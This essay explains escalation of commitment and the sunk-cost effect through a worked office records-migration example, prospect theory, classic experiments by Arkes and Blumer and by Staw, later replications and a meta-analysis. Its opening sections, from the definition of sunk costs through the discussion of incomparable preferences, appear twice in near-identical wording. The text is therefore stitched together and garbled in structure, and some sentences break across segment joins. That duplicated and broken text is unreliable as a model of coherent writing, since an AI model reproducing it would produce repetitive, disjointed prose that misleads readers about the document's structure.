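# Escalation of commitment and sunk costs: why reversible steps often go unreversed

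## Sunk costs, escalation and two meanings of reversible

Escalation of commitment is the tendency of people and organisations to keep investing in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns the narrower idea of sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Planners often defend a risky step on the ground that it is reversible, meaning that someone can undo it if it turns out badly. Whether anyone will undo it is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on how people treat what they have already invested.

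Suppose an office is moving its records from an old computer system to a new one in five monthly steps, a fifth of the records at a time. Each step costs $20,000, and the contractor has agreed to undo any completed step for $5,000. The office expects the finished system to save it $150,000 compared with the old one, so the total cost of $100,000 looks worthwhile. After the second step, searches are slow, staff have begun to keep private copies of files, and the manager's honest estimate of the savings has fallen to $30,000. Staff cannot work for long with records split across two systems, so the office must either finish the move or undo the completed steps.

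### What a decision to continue should weigh

Economists advise comparing each option's future benefits with its future costs and ignoring past ones. Going on would cost the office another $60,000 and bring in $30,000, a loss of $30,000. Going back would cost $10,000 and bring in nothing, so the office would lose $20,000 less than by going on.

The $40,000 spent in the first two months is gone whether the office goes back or continues. The manager may object that going back wastes this money, but counting it lowers both totals by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

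| | Future benefit | Future cost | Balance from now on | Balance with the spent $40,000 included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | $30,000 | $60,000 | −$30,000 | −$70,000 |
| Go back | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | −$50,000 |

Let B be the benefit of finishing, C the remaining cost, S the sum already spent, and X the exit cost, or the future cost of stopping and undoing. Going on is better when B − C − S > −X − S. The S cancels, which leaves B > C − X. For the office, C − X is $50,000, so the manager should go on if the savings look likely to exceed $50,000 and go back if they don't.

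The exit cost does belong in the comparison. It makes continuing easier to justify, so an expensive exit can be a sound reason to carry on with something mediocre. But when people talk about "the cost of pulling out", they tend to mix up X and S. Gresham College's *Knee deep in the big muddy*, a lecture on escalation, attributes persistence to the sheer cost of quitting, and includes in that cost the pressure decision-makers feel to justify the time, money and effort they have put in. The contractor's $10,000 is an exit cost for the office. The manager's discomfort about the $40,000 is also real, but it falls on the manager and has no bearing on which system the office should use.

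The UK Treasury's current guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), instructs officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. It adds that they should still consider what else they could do with the things the money bought, such as selling them. Suppose the software supplier would refund $8,000 of licence fees if the office cancelled now. Then only $32,000 of the $40,000 is sunk, and going back costs a net $2,000.

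Past spending can also matter indirectly, in ways the rule already allows for. The first two steps reduced the remaining cost from $100,000 to $60,000. If the manager's estimate had fallen to $70,000 instead of $30,000, the office should therefore finish the project, even though in hindsight it should never have started. Past spending is also evidence about future costs. If the first two steps had cost double the quoted price, the manager would have reason to expect the same of the other three, so the larger past bill should make the office less inclined to continue.

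The philosopher Ryan Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that honouring sunk costs is not always a mistake, because people reasonably care about the story others can tell of them. Carrying on with a project may keep alive a plausible story in which they have not suffered what Doody calls diachronic misfortune (roughly, a run of choices over time that together turned out badly). One can accept this and still hold that only future costs and benefits should count, because a better reputation is a future benefit. But a manager who continues a project to protect their reputation may benefit personally while harming the office.

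*Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) raises a different challenge. It rejects the standard assumption in economics that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, and works out what rational choice looks like without it. Suppose the office cannot rank the two systems because one protects privacy better and the other is faster. If it felt free to switch whenever neither looked clearly better, it could pay to go back, pay again to migrate, and end up where it started with less money. Sticking with the choice already made prevents this. The argument seems right to me when the options can't be ranked, but it doesn't help a manager who can see that continuing is $20,000 worse.

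## Sunk costs, escalation and two meanings of reversible

Escalation of commitment is the tendency of people and organisations to keep investing in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have studied it since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns a narrower idea, the sunk cost, which is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and that no present choice can recover. Planners often defend a risky step as reversible, meaning that someone can undo it if it turns out badly. But whether anyone will undo it depends a good deal on how people treat what they have already invested.

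Suppose an office is moving its records from an old computer system to a new one in five monthly steps, a fifth of the records at a time. Each step costs $20,000, and the contractor has agreed to undo any completed step for $5,000. The office expects the finished system to save it $150,000 compared with the old one, so spending $100,000 in total looks worthwhile. After the second step, searches in the new system are slow, staff have begun to keep private copies of files, and the manager's new estimate of the savings is $30,000. Nobody can work for long with records split across two systems, so the office has to either finish the move or undo it.

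### What a decision to continue should weigh

Economists' rule for such a choice is to compare what each option will cost and bring in from now on, and to ignore the rest. Going on would cost the office another $60,000 and bring in $30,000, a loss of $30,000. Going back would cost $10,000 and bring in nothing, so the office would lose $20,000 less by going back.

The $40,000 that the office spent in the first two months is gone whether the manager goes back or continues. The manager may object that going back wastes this money, but counting it lowers the totals for both options by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

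| | Future benefit | Future cost | Balance from now on | Balance with the spent $40,000 included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | $30,000 | $60,000 | −$30,000 | −$70,000 |
| Go back | $0 | $10,000 | −$10,000 | −$50,000 |

Let B be the benefit of finishing, C the remaining cost, S the sum already spent, and X the exit cost, which is the future cost of stopping and undoing. Going on is better when B − C − S > −X − S. The S cancels, which leaves B > C − X. For the office, C − X is $50,000, so the manager should go on if the savings look likely to exceed that and go back otherwise.

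The exit cost belongs in the comparison, because an expensive exit can be a sound reason to continue with something mediocre. But people talking about "the cost of pulling out" tend not to separate X from S. Gresham College's *Knee deep in the big muddy*, a lecture on escalation, attributes persistence to the sheer cost of quitting, and includes in that cost the pressure decision-makers may feel to justify the time, money and effort they have put in. The contractor's $10,000 is an exit cost for the office. The manager's discomfort about the $40,000 is also real, but it falls on the manager and doesn't affect which system would serve the office better.

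The UK Treasury's current guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), instructs officials to leave sunk costs out of an appraisal. But they should still consider what else they could do with the things the money bought, such as selling them. If the software supplier would refund $8,000 of licence fees for cancelling now, only $32,000 of the office's $40,000 is sunk, and going back costs a net $2,000.

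Past spending can also matter indirectly, in ways the rule already allows for. The first two steps reduced the remaining cost from $100,000 to $60,000. If the manager's estimate had fallen to $70,000 instead of $30,000, the office should therefore finish the project, even though in hindsight it should not have started it. Past spending is also evidence of future costs. If the first two steps had cost double the quoted price, the manager would have reason to expect the same of the other three, so the higher past spending should make the office less inclined to continue.

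The philosopher Ryan Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that honouring sunk costs is not always a mistake, because people are social creatures who reasonably care about the story others can tell about them. Continuing a project may preserve a plausible story in which they have not suffered "diachronic misfortune", Doody's term for (roughly) a series of choices over time that together turned out badly. This argument is compatible with the rule of ignoring sunk costs, because a better reputation is a future benefit. But a manager who continues a project to protect their own reputation may benefit at the office's expense.

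A different challenge rejects the standard economic assumption that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) works out what rational choice looks like without that assumption. Suppose the office cannot rank the two systems because one protects privacy better and the other is faster. If it felt free to switch whenever neither looked clearly better, it could pay to go back, pay again to migrate, and end up where it started with less money. Sticking with the choice already made prevents this. That reasoning seems right when the options can't be ranked, but it doesn't help a manager who can see that going on is $20,000 worse.

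IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article about this work, contrasts Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding despite mounting evidence that it could never make a profit, with Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 desktop computer. The Lisa failed after its launch in 1983, but its windows, icons and mouse-driven menus went into the Macintosh a year later. It is a weaker counterexample to the rule of ignoring sunk costs than it looks, because a reusable interface is a future benefit that anyone who foresaw it should have counted. The example also relies on hindsight that Apple's managers did not have.

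### The sunk-cost effect and escalation of commitment

One way people depart from the rule is the sunk-cost effect, a greater tendency to continue something because of what they have already spent on it. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates it with a football game in a blizzard. A man has won his ticket in a radio contest, and his friend has paid $12 to come along. The winner sees the snow and decides to stay home, but his friend wants to go so as not to waste the $12. The blizzard is the same for both of them, and the $12 is gone whether or not the friend goes.

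People also use sunk costs openly as an argument. When the US Congress reviewed funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981, Senator Denton objected that ending a project with $1.1 billion already invested would be an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer caution that the waterway's defenders may have had other motives. A politician's stated reason is weak evidence of their actual motive, though it suggests they thought the audience would find it persuasive.

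Escalation of commitment, whatever its cause, means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. In their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases in which a person invests further despite objective evidence that continuing is unwise. Disappointing results alone are not enough, because many struggling projects deserve more money. A manager who finishes the migration because she still expects it to save $70,000 has persisted without escalating.

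Sunk costs are only one of the causes of escalation that Kelly and Milkman list. Another is self-justification, which is continuing in order to show oneself or others that an earlier decision was right. People can also be more willing to continue because a project is nearly finished, whatever it has cost so far (the completion effect). So a manager who goes on at an estimate of $30,000 is escalating, but the reason might be the $40,000, a promise to the board, or the wish to see the project finished. The sunk-cost effect can also occur without escalation. A manager who finishes at $70,000 purely because of the money already spent has made the right decision for a bad reason, which an observer could not detect from the decision alone.

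This makes escalation hard to identify outside a laboratory, because the observer needs to know what the prospects were when the person decided. The eventual outcome is a poor guide to that, since a project can fail after reasonable decisions at every stage or succeed after reckless ones.

Research on escalation and sunk costs developed in separate disciplines. In organisational psychology, it began with Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, which examined people who had to make another funding decision after their own earlier one had gone badly. In economics, it began with Richard Thaler's 1980 paper *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice*. Thaler's interest came partly from an incident he retold in his Nobel lecture, *From Cashews to Nudges* (2018). He and his friend Jeffrey had tickets to a game but stayed at home because of a snowstorm, and Jeffrey remarked that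 they would have gone if they had paid full price. In 1985, Arkes and Blumer, psychologists at Ohio University, ran a series of direct tests of the sunk cost effect.

These strands did not always concern the same kind of choice. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, complain that the literature "compares apples and oranges", and they follow earlier researchers in separating two types of decision. A progress decision is whether to spend more on an unfinished project, which brings benefits only if it is completed. Abandoning it forfeits what has already been invested. The office after month two faces a progress decision, as did the governments behind Concorde. A utilization decision is whether, or how much, to use something already fully paid for. Roth and colleagues give the example of a person with a theatre ticket who is invited to dinner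 the same evening and goes to the play despite preferring the dinner. If the office had finished the migration but kept the old system running, its staff would face a utilization decision every morning when they chose which system to open.

The distinction affects what a study can show. In a utilization decision nothing remains to be built, so a preference for the more expensive ticket is fairly clear evidence that the price paid is influencing the choice. In a progress decision each payment raises the sum spent and brings the project closer to completion. After two of its five steps, the office has spent 40 per cent of the budget and done 40 per cent of the work. If the manager is reluctant to stop, either fact could explain it.

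### Technically reversible and practically irreversible

Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, finds "reversibility" poorly defined in writing about decisions and proposes "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". On this view reversibility comes in degrees and depends on how long the effects last, what revoking the action costs, and how well a substitute can replace the original. In the office, for example, undoing two steps will not put every file back exactly where it was, with the same timestamps and folder names, but if staff can find and use their records as before, the reversal has restored what the old system was for. Verbruggen also treats revoking costs as dependent on time, so any estimate of them applies to a particular date.

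A step is technically reversible if someone could undo it with available means at an acceptable cost. It is practically irreversible if it is technically reversible but the people with the power to undo it are very unlikely to do so when things go badly. The definition specifies "when things go badly" because an office that is happy with its new system is also unlikely to go back, but loses nothing by keeping it.

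Some people have counted on practical irreversibility. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who said in 1981 that the industry would prevail over its opponents by quietly starting construction of new plants, so that by the time a legal challenge came "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A government could still halt construction at that point, but the executive was betting that none would once enough money had been spent.

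A step can be reversed only if an exit is available, someone notices that it is needed, and someone with the authority is willing to use it. In *De-escalating Information Technology Projects*, Montealegre and Keil studied the badly troubled baggage system at Denver International Airport, an airport-wide, computer-controlled network for moving luggage. They divided the project's de-escalation, the process of reducing or ending commitment to a failing course of action, into four phases. People recognised the problem, re-examined the existing course, and searched for an alternative before carrying out an exit strategy. The model is based on one case, so other projects may well go through the phases in another order or skip some.

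Engineers and contract lawyers can do a lot to keep reversal available, with backups, cancellation clauses and quoted prices for undoing work. Monitoring helps people notice reasons to reverse. Willingness is harder to arrange in advance, and a lack of it can undermine the other two conditions. Kelly and Milkman describe how people who have committed to a choice seek out evidence that supports it and discount evidence that does not, so a manager who does not want to stop may also be slow to see a reason to. If the manager waits long enough, the option to reverse may disappear, for instance when the contractor moves on or the old system's licence lapses.

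After month two, the records office can still go back. The contractor has quoted $10,000 for the reversal, and the manager knows that the estimate has dropped to $30,000. It is unclear whether the manager will sign the order, with $40,000 spent and two-fifths of the work done.

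## How money already spent and nearness to completion favour continuing

If the office manager is reluctant to go back, the cause could be the money already spent or the work already done. Psychologists have explanations for both but have had trouble designing experiments that separate the two.

### Why an earlier loss can make the next one look smaller

Thaler's explanation of the sunk-cost effect, as Arkes and Blumer describe it, starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually the position they started from. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. So losing $10 bothers someone who is already down $100 less than it bothers someone who has lost nothing.

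Thaler applied this to the ticket holder in the snowstorm. The ticket's price is p, the storm's discomfort is c, and L(x) is how bad a loss of x feels. To isolate the effect of the ticket's price, the enjoyment of the game is assumed to be worth L(c), which exactly offsets the discomfort, so a person with a free ticket would be indifferent between going and staying home. A person who paid and stays home feels a loss of L(p). A person who paid and goes feels the combined loss of price and discomfort, L(c + p), but also gets the enjoyment, L(c). The ticket holder therefore goes if L(c) − L(c + p) > −L(p).

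Suppose a ticket costs $12 and a storm is as unpleasant as losing $20. The pain of losing x dollars is often modelled as L(x) = 2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent is below 1, so each further dollar lost hurts less, and the factor of 2.25 gives losses extra weight relative to gains.

| | Felt value |
|---|---|
| Enjoyment of the game | +31.4 |
| Ticket price and discomfort together ($32) | −47.5 |
| **Going to the game** | **−16.1** |
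| **Staying at home ($12 lost)** | **−20.0** |

The ticket holder goes to the game because, with $12 already lost, the storm adds only 27.5 to the felt loss, less than the 31.4 the game is worth.

The loss weight of 2.25 multiplies every term, so it doesn't affect the choice. With an exponent of 1, going and staying would both come to −27. The ticket holder goes out in the snow because the curve flattens as losses grow, but this effect is fairly weak. If the storm were as bad as losing $24 rather than $20, the ticket holder would stay at home, like the person with the free ticket. The explanation also works only if the ticket holder still measures gains and losses from before the purchase. Someone who has already written off the $12 is in the same position as the person with the free ticket.

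Arkes and Blumer extend the argument to unfinished projects. An investor who is already well behind would feel a small further loss only slightly but would feel much better after breaking even, and so becomes more willing to gamble. They cite a 1956 finding that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many people at the track are losing. They also point to the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to certain outcomes, which discourages stopping a project because stopping turns a possible loss into a certain one.

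Suppose the finished system in the records office will either save $100,000, which would recover everything, or save nothing. Going back fixes the total loss at $50,000. A manager who ignores sunk costs would go on only if the chance of success were above 50 per cent. A manager who feels losses along the curve above would go on if it were above about 46 per cent. At 30 per cent, which matches the actual estimate of $30,000, both would go back. The certainty effect would widen the gap between the two thresholds, but the flattening curve alone explains persistence only in close cases.

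The evidence for the curve is mixed. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (Li and Feldman, 2025) repeated 17 well-known problems from Thaler's work, with about 500 Americans answering each. As prospect theory predicts, 56 per cent chose an even chance of losing $200 or nothing over a sure loss of $100, whereas only 16 per cent gambled over the equivalent gains. But 86 per cent thought losing $9 would hurt more after a loss of $30 than on its own. For an earlier loss of $1,000, after which the curve implies that another $9 should hardly hurt, 79 per cent still thought so. People were also less willing to take an even bet of $9 after imagining a $30 loss than after imagining a $30 win (17 against 28 per cent).

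These answers make it hard to believe that people generally mind a new loss less when they are already behind. They don't refute Thaler's account of the ticket, because they concern separate losses, while the ticket and the storm belong to one outing.

### Reluctance to appear wasteful

Arkes and Blumer thought prospect theory described the pattern but did not explain the motive. They proposed that people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted the earlier money.

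In one of their scenarios, the choices don't differ in future costs or benefits. You buy a TV dinner on sale for $3, then invite a friend and have to pay $5 for a second, identical one. The friend cancels after you have heated both, and you can eat only one. Of the 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 would eat the $3 one. Throwing away the $5 dinner presumably seemed more wasteful, although the $8 was already spent either way.

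In another scenario, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers a press for $10,000 that is 50 per cent faster than the owner's and costs half as much to run. When the earlier purchase was trucks, 49 of 64 students would take the offer, compared with only 43 of 81 when it was a press. Having already bought a press made people less willing to spend. Thaler's account doesn't obviously predict this, but a wish not to make the first press look like a waste explains it well.

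Arkes studied waste again in a 1996 paper with three small experiments. In the most useful one, a company has spent $40,000 on a tent project that is 90 per cent complete when a competitor releases a better, cheaper product. The owner can pay to finish the project or sell what exists for $5,000. In one version the buyer wants it for scrap, and in the other the buyer is a roofer who will use it. When the buyer wanted scrap, 23 of 26 people said they would finish the project, compared with 19 of 29 when the buyer was the roofer. The money spent, the progress made and the sale price were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

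Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated all three experiments with 659 Americans. In the tent scenario they found a difference in the same direction, but the effect size was 0.09, compared with 0.23 in the original, and the confidence interval reached zero. The second scenario, about a man who has passed up a discounted pack of cinema tickets and may then refuse to buy a single ticket, also replicated with a smaller effect. The third experiment, which did not replicate, offered some people a rebate on outdated tax software and others the same final price without a rebate. The rebate made no detectable difference to who bought the new version. But participants did not see the two offers as differing in wastefulness as Arkes had intended, so this result is little evidence for or against his theory. Judging from the tent scenario, waste aversion seems real but too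 weak to explain most people's decisions to finish.

### Using what one has already paid for

The simplest tests of the sunk-cost effect are utilization decisions, in which people choose whether to use something they have already bought and have no project to complete. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, then discovered that both were on the same weekend. In the scenario, they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and could use only one ticket, yet 33 of the 61 students chose Michigan.

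Arkes and Blumer regarded this as one of their purest demonstrations, but a later experiment in the same paper makes it less convincing. In that version, students had won a free trip on the radio and could choose either destination. They again expected to prefer Wisconsin, and learned from a travel agent that the Michigan trip was worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Of 86 students, 44 chose Michigan, nearly the same proportion as before, although nobody had spent anything. Arkes and Blumer were testing whether the effect is stronger when people's own money is at stake, and they drew no firm conclusion. But the result suggests that some people simply took the higher price as a sign of a better trip. The size of the effect was not very stable either, since about a third of 181 other students chose Michigan when they answered the original question.

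The theatre experiment avoids this problem because the buyers all got the same product and paid real money. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre to pay the full price of $15, or $13 or $8. After they excluded six people who had bought as couples, the groups had 18, 19 and 17 people. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for the $13 buyers and 3.29 for the $8 buyers. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

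The design is clever, but the result is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither comparison would have passed the usual threshold on a two-tailed test. Their overall analysis of the whole season found no significant effect of price. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 one, which is odd if the amount sunk is what matters.

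Later experiments are more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), people counted letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $10. Those who succeeded could then swap it for free for a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had worked for the worse lottery, 23 per cent kept it. People can also become attached to things they were given (the endowment effect), so another 197 received the worse lottery as a gift before getting the same offer, and 7 per cent of them kept it. The difference of about 16 percentage points can be attributed to the work. A few people may have clicked past the offer because they were tired of counting letters, but the swap had no drawback and there was nothing left to finish.

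Li and Feldman also tested Thaler's snowstorm prediction, which he had never backed with data. In their study, 32 per cent of people said they would go to the game if they had paid $40 for the tickets, against 14 per cent if friends had given them the tickets, so most would stay at home either way. The same people answered both questions, which may have made the contrast more obvious than it would be in real life.

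Thaler also predicted that someone who has paid for a year's tennis membership will keep playing despite the pain of tennis elbow. When Li and Feldman asked participants to imagine having paid a $300 fee, only 24 per cent said they would keep playing. Li and Feldman count this as evidence against the prediction, but they had no comparison group with free membership, so the fee may still have raised the percentage.

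Some experiments have found no sunk-cost effect, including two that Roth and colleagues describe. In a computer treasure hunt, players mostly ignored what they had paid to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. In a field experiment in Zambia, households that paid more for a water treatment did not use it more.

### Money spent and work completed

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90 per cent complete when another firm began selling a similar plane that was faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 per cent of the budget to finish. Other students read that the rival plane was already on sale when an employee proposed spending the company's last $1 million on developing a plane that radar could not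 detect. Only 10 of these 60 students said they would start the project.

Arkes and Blumer realised that a $1 million plane might sound inferior, so they also tried a version in which the new project cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 participants agreed to start it. Neither comparison holds everything else equal, because finishing and starting produce different planes in the first, and starting costs ten times as much as finishing in the second.

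Many of the 41 students may therefore have been following the economists' rule. In a separate run of the experiment, students who read about the unfinished plane rated its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, while those who read about the unstarted one gave it 34. The scenario doesn't give revenue figures, but if a failed plane brings in nothing, spending the last $1 million at those odds is justified if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million. Starting a $10 million plane would require over $29 million. Some of the higher rating may be inflated, as Arkes and Blumer say, but a nearly built plane has also got past many of the problems that could make a new one fail.

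The office's figures show how quickly this legitimate reason to finish can grow.

| Steps completed | Cost to finish | Cost to undo | Finish if expected savings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $80,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| 2 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

With expected savings of $30,000, the manager should go back if two steps are done but continue to the end if three are. So a manager who pays for the third step only to avoid wasting the first two will then have a good reason to pay for the rest.

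The completion effect is an extra willingness to finish a project as it nears completion, beyond what the smaller remaining cost justifies. To detect it, an experimenter has to vary how much of the work is complete while keeping the remaining cost and expected benefit the same. A test for a sunk-cost effect must instead vary how much people paid for the same amount of progress. For example, two offices might each have one of five steps left, at a cost of $20,000, but one paid full price for the first four steps and the other paid half. If the first office is more eager to finish, the difference must be due to the money already spent.

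Garland's 1990 experiments found that willingness to fund a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent, but that share also measured progress. In 1993 Conlon and Garland varied spending and completion independently. They found that willingness to continue depended mainly on completion, and that spending explained little beyond that. In 1998 they proposed that finishing becomes a goal in itself as the end approaches. Roth and colleagues list both papers, along with a 2000 paper by Boehne and Paese, among work arguing that researchers have often confused the completion effect with the sunk-cost effect. This is a serious problem for the plane scenario, but it doesn't affect the theatre tickets or the lotteries, where there was nothing to complete.

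A more recent experiment separates the effect of money already spent from that of a lower remaining cost. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) recruited 821 Americans to repeat three studies that Dilip Soman had published in 2001. In one, people choose whether to enter a competition with a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump. Last year's winner also worked on a rocket engine, which makes the pump more attractive. When people imagined having already spent money on the engine, 31 per cent chose it, compared with 11 per cent when they had spent nothing on either. Both designs needed the same further investment, so a lower remaining cost cannot explain the difference. But the engine was also the only project already under way, so some people may have chosen it because they wanted to finish what they had started.

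### Time and mental effort

Soman's main claim was that people are less sensitive to sunk time than to sunk money because they don't keep accounts of their time. His original rocket study found no effect of sunk time, but Petrov and colleagues found a clear one. In their study, 34 per cent of participants chose the engine after imagining that they had spent time on it, compared with 7 per cent otherwise. This effect was at least as large as the one they found for money.

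Their replication of another study did support Soman. People imagined holding tickets to a play and to a rock concert that they would enjoy more. When they had spent more money on the play ticket, 48 per cent chose the play, compared with 13 per cent when they had spent more time getting it. The gap may partly have the same cause as the preference for the Michigan ski trip, since a high price suggests a good show more clearly than a long time spent getting a ticket does.

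Soman also reported that teaching people to think about time as economists do made them more sensitive to sunk time. Petrov and colleagues found no such effect, but they used a short reading passage instead of his class, so this test followed his study less closely than the other two.

Evidence on mental effort has been even less consistent. In 2009 Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people were more likely to stick with a product if choosing it had taken more mental work, but Otto failed to replicate this in several attempts the following year. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, in *Throwing good effort after bad*, suggested that sunk effort might matter more in progress decisions. Participants decided whether to do quick sums for "projects" that, once finished, had a 40, 50 or 60 per cent chance of paying $1. Some projects took two sums to finish. Participants were much more willing to do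 a sum when they had already done one for the same project. Having already done an easy sum multiplied the odds of agreeing to the next one by about 4.5 among 36 people in the laboratory and by about 8 among 89 people online.

This comparison has the same weakness as the plane scenario, because a project with one sum already done is also closer to paying out. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that it had taken up more time as well. Comparing hard first sums with easy ones is a better test, since both leave the project at the same stage. On average, a hard first sum did not make people more likely to continue than an easy one. It did so only when the second sum was also hard.

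Selection might explain even that, because participants reached the second sum only if they had agreed to do the first, and people who accept one hard sum are probably more willing to accept another. The statistical analysis accounted for differences in participants' general willingness, but not for differences in how much hard sums put them off. I therefore think these experiments are good evidence that people like to continue what they have begun, but weak evidence that the amount of effort already spent matters.

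### How large the effect is

Roth and colleagues combined the results of experiments from 1976 to 2013 that varied how much money people had already spent. They report 98 effect sizes in the abstract but 100 in the main results table. Each effect is the difference, in standard deviations, between how inclined the groups with higher and lower sunk costs were to continue. An effect of 0.5 means that the average person in the higher group is more inclined to continue than about 69 per cent of the lower group.

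| Type of decision | Effect sizes | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 38 | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.80 |
| Progress | 62 | 0.44 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| All | 100 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The difference between the two types of decision is small enough to be due to chance. The average for progress decisions probably overstates the influence of money already spent, because Roth and colleagues had to use the effects as published and could not separate sunk costs from nearness to completion and other motives for continuing.

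Time seems to have opposite effects on utilization and progress decisions. In utilization decisions, the average effect was 0.89 soon after payment and below 0.3 after longer delays, which fits the fading difference among the theatregoers. One explanation is that people gradually write off a payment in their minds. In progress decisions, the effect was larger after long delays, but longer-running projects have usually also absorbed more work and come closer to completion.

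These averages may be too high if researchers tended not to publish experiments that found nothing. Roth and colleagues report only one check for this, a "fail-safe" calculation that it would take 148 missing studies with no effect to bring the overall average down to 0.2. This check is weak because it assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero, when some may have found the opposite effect. It also doesn't examine whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Later replications give more reason for concern, since every significant effect from Soman's and Arkes's papers that Petrov and colleagues or Zhu and Feldman retested came out smaller, and some disappeared.

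Most of the participants were also students. In progress decisions, the average effect was 0.55 across the 46 student samples and −0.21 across the 12 samples of other people, with a confidence interval from −0.68 to 0.26 for the second group. Twelve samples is a small number, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once Roth and colleagues controlled for other differences between the studies. Still, the evidence that sunk money alone keeps projects going is considerably weaker for people like the office manager than for undergraduates.

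## How responsibility for an earlier decision affects the next one

The office manager chose and paid for the new records system, so going back would mean admitting a mistake. Someone who took over the job after month two would face the same costs and estimate of savings, but would have no decision of their own to defend. Barry Staw's 1976 experiment compared people in these two positions, and much of the later work on responsibility and escalation has used its design.

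### Staw's experiment

Staw gave 240 business students a case about a fictitious company whose earnings had been falling for years. Its directors had approved an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to either the consumer or the industrial products division. About half of the students played the executive who made this choice. They read ten years of financial figures, picked a division and briefly explained why. The rest read that a predecessor had already picked one.

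The second part of the case was set five years later. Some students saw figures in which the funded division had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and others saw the reverse. They all divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked, and Staw recorded how much they gave to the one that had received the first $10 million.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, report that students who had made the first choice themselves put an average of 64.8 per cent of the new money ($13.0 million) into their chosen division when it was doing badly, but 46.0 per cent ($9.2 million) when it was doing well. Bad results had a weaker effect on students who had inherited the choice.

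The $13.0 million is not by itself evidence of bias. A struggling division may need money more than a thriving one, and research can take longer than five years to pay off. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the case gave students too little information to make an economically sound decision, so they could reasonably favour either division.

The evidence for self-justification is instead an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the results) depends on another (who made the first choice). In terms of the average amounts given to the funded division, the interaction is

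(own choice, bad results − own choice, good results) − (inherited choice, bad results − inherited choice, good results).

The first bracket comes to about $3.8 million. A general reason to support struggling divisions would raise both brackets equally, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A constant preference for one's own choices would raise both terms in the first bracket, so it cancels too. The remaining difference is the extra money people give only when their own choice has turned out badly and they have something to justify. A simple average for the students who chose would combine all three effects.

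### Defending a choice or still preferring it

Staw's explanation draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce it. A student who thinks of themselves as a capable decision-maker learns that their choice has lost money, which threatens that view. They could accept that they chose badly, or they could protect their self-image by defending the choice, for instance by treating the losses as a temporary setback. They can also defend it by giving the division more money, and a recovery would prove them right. Someone who inherited the choice can accept the same figures without feeling threatened.

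Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed a simpler explanation in 2009. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, whereas people who inherit a predecessor's choice might have preferred the other. Suppose that, after bad results, the funded division gets $12 million from anyone who originally favoured it and $8 million from anyone who favoured the other, regardless of who made the decision. Those who chose it will give $12 million on average. Those who inherited the choice will give $10 million if their preferences are evenly split. The $2 million difference would look like an effect of responsibility, even though nobody was trying to justify an earlier decision.

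*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) summarises two studies by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Once the researchers accounted for people's initial preferences, responsibility for the earlier decision no longer predicted how much people reinvested in a hypothetical company or whether they stuck with a strategy for a task.

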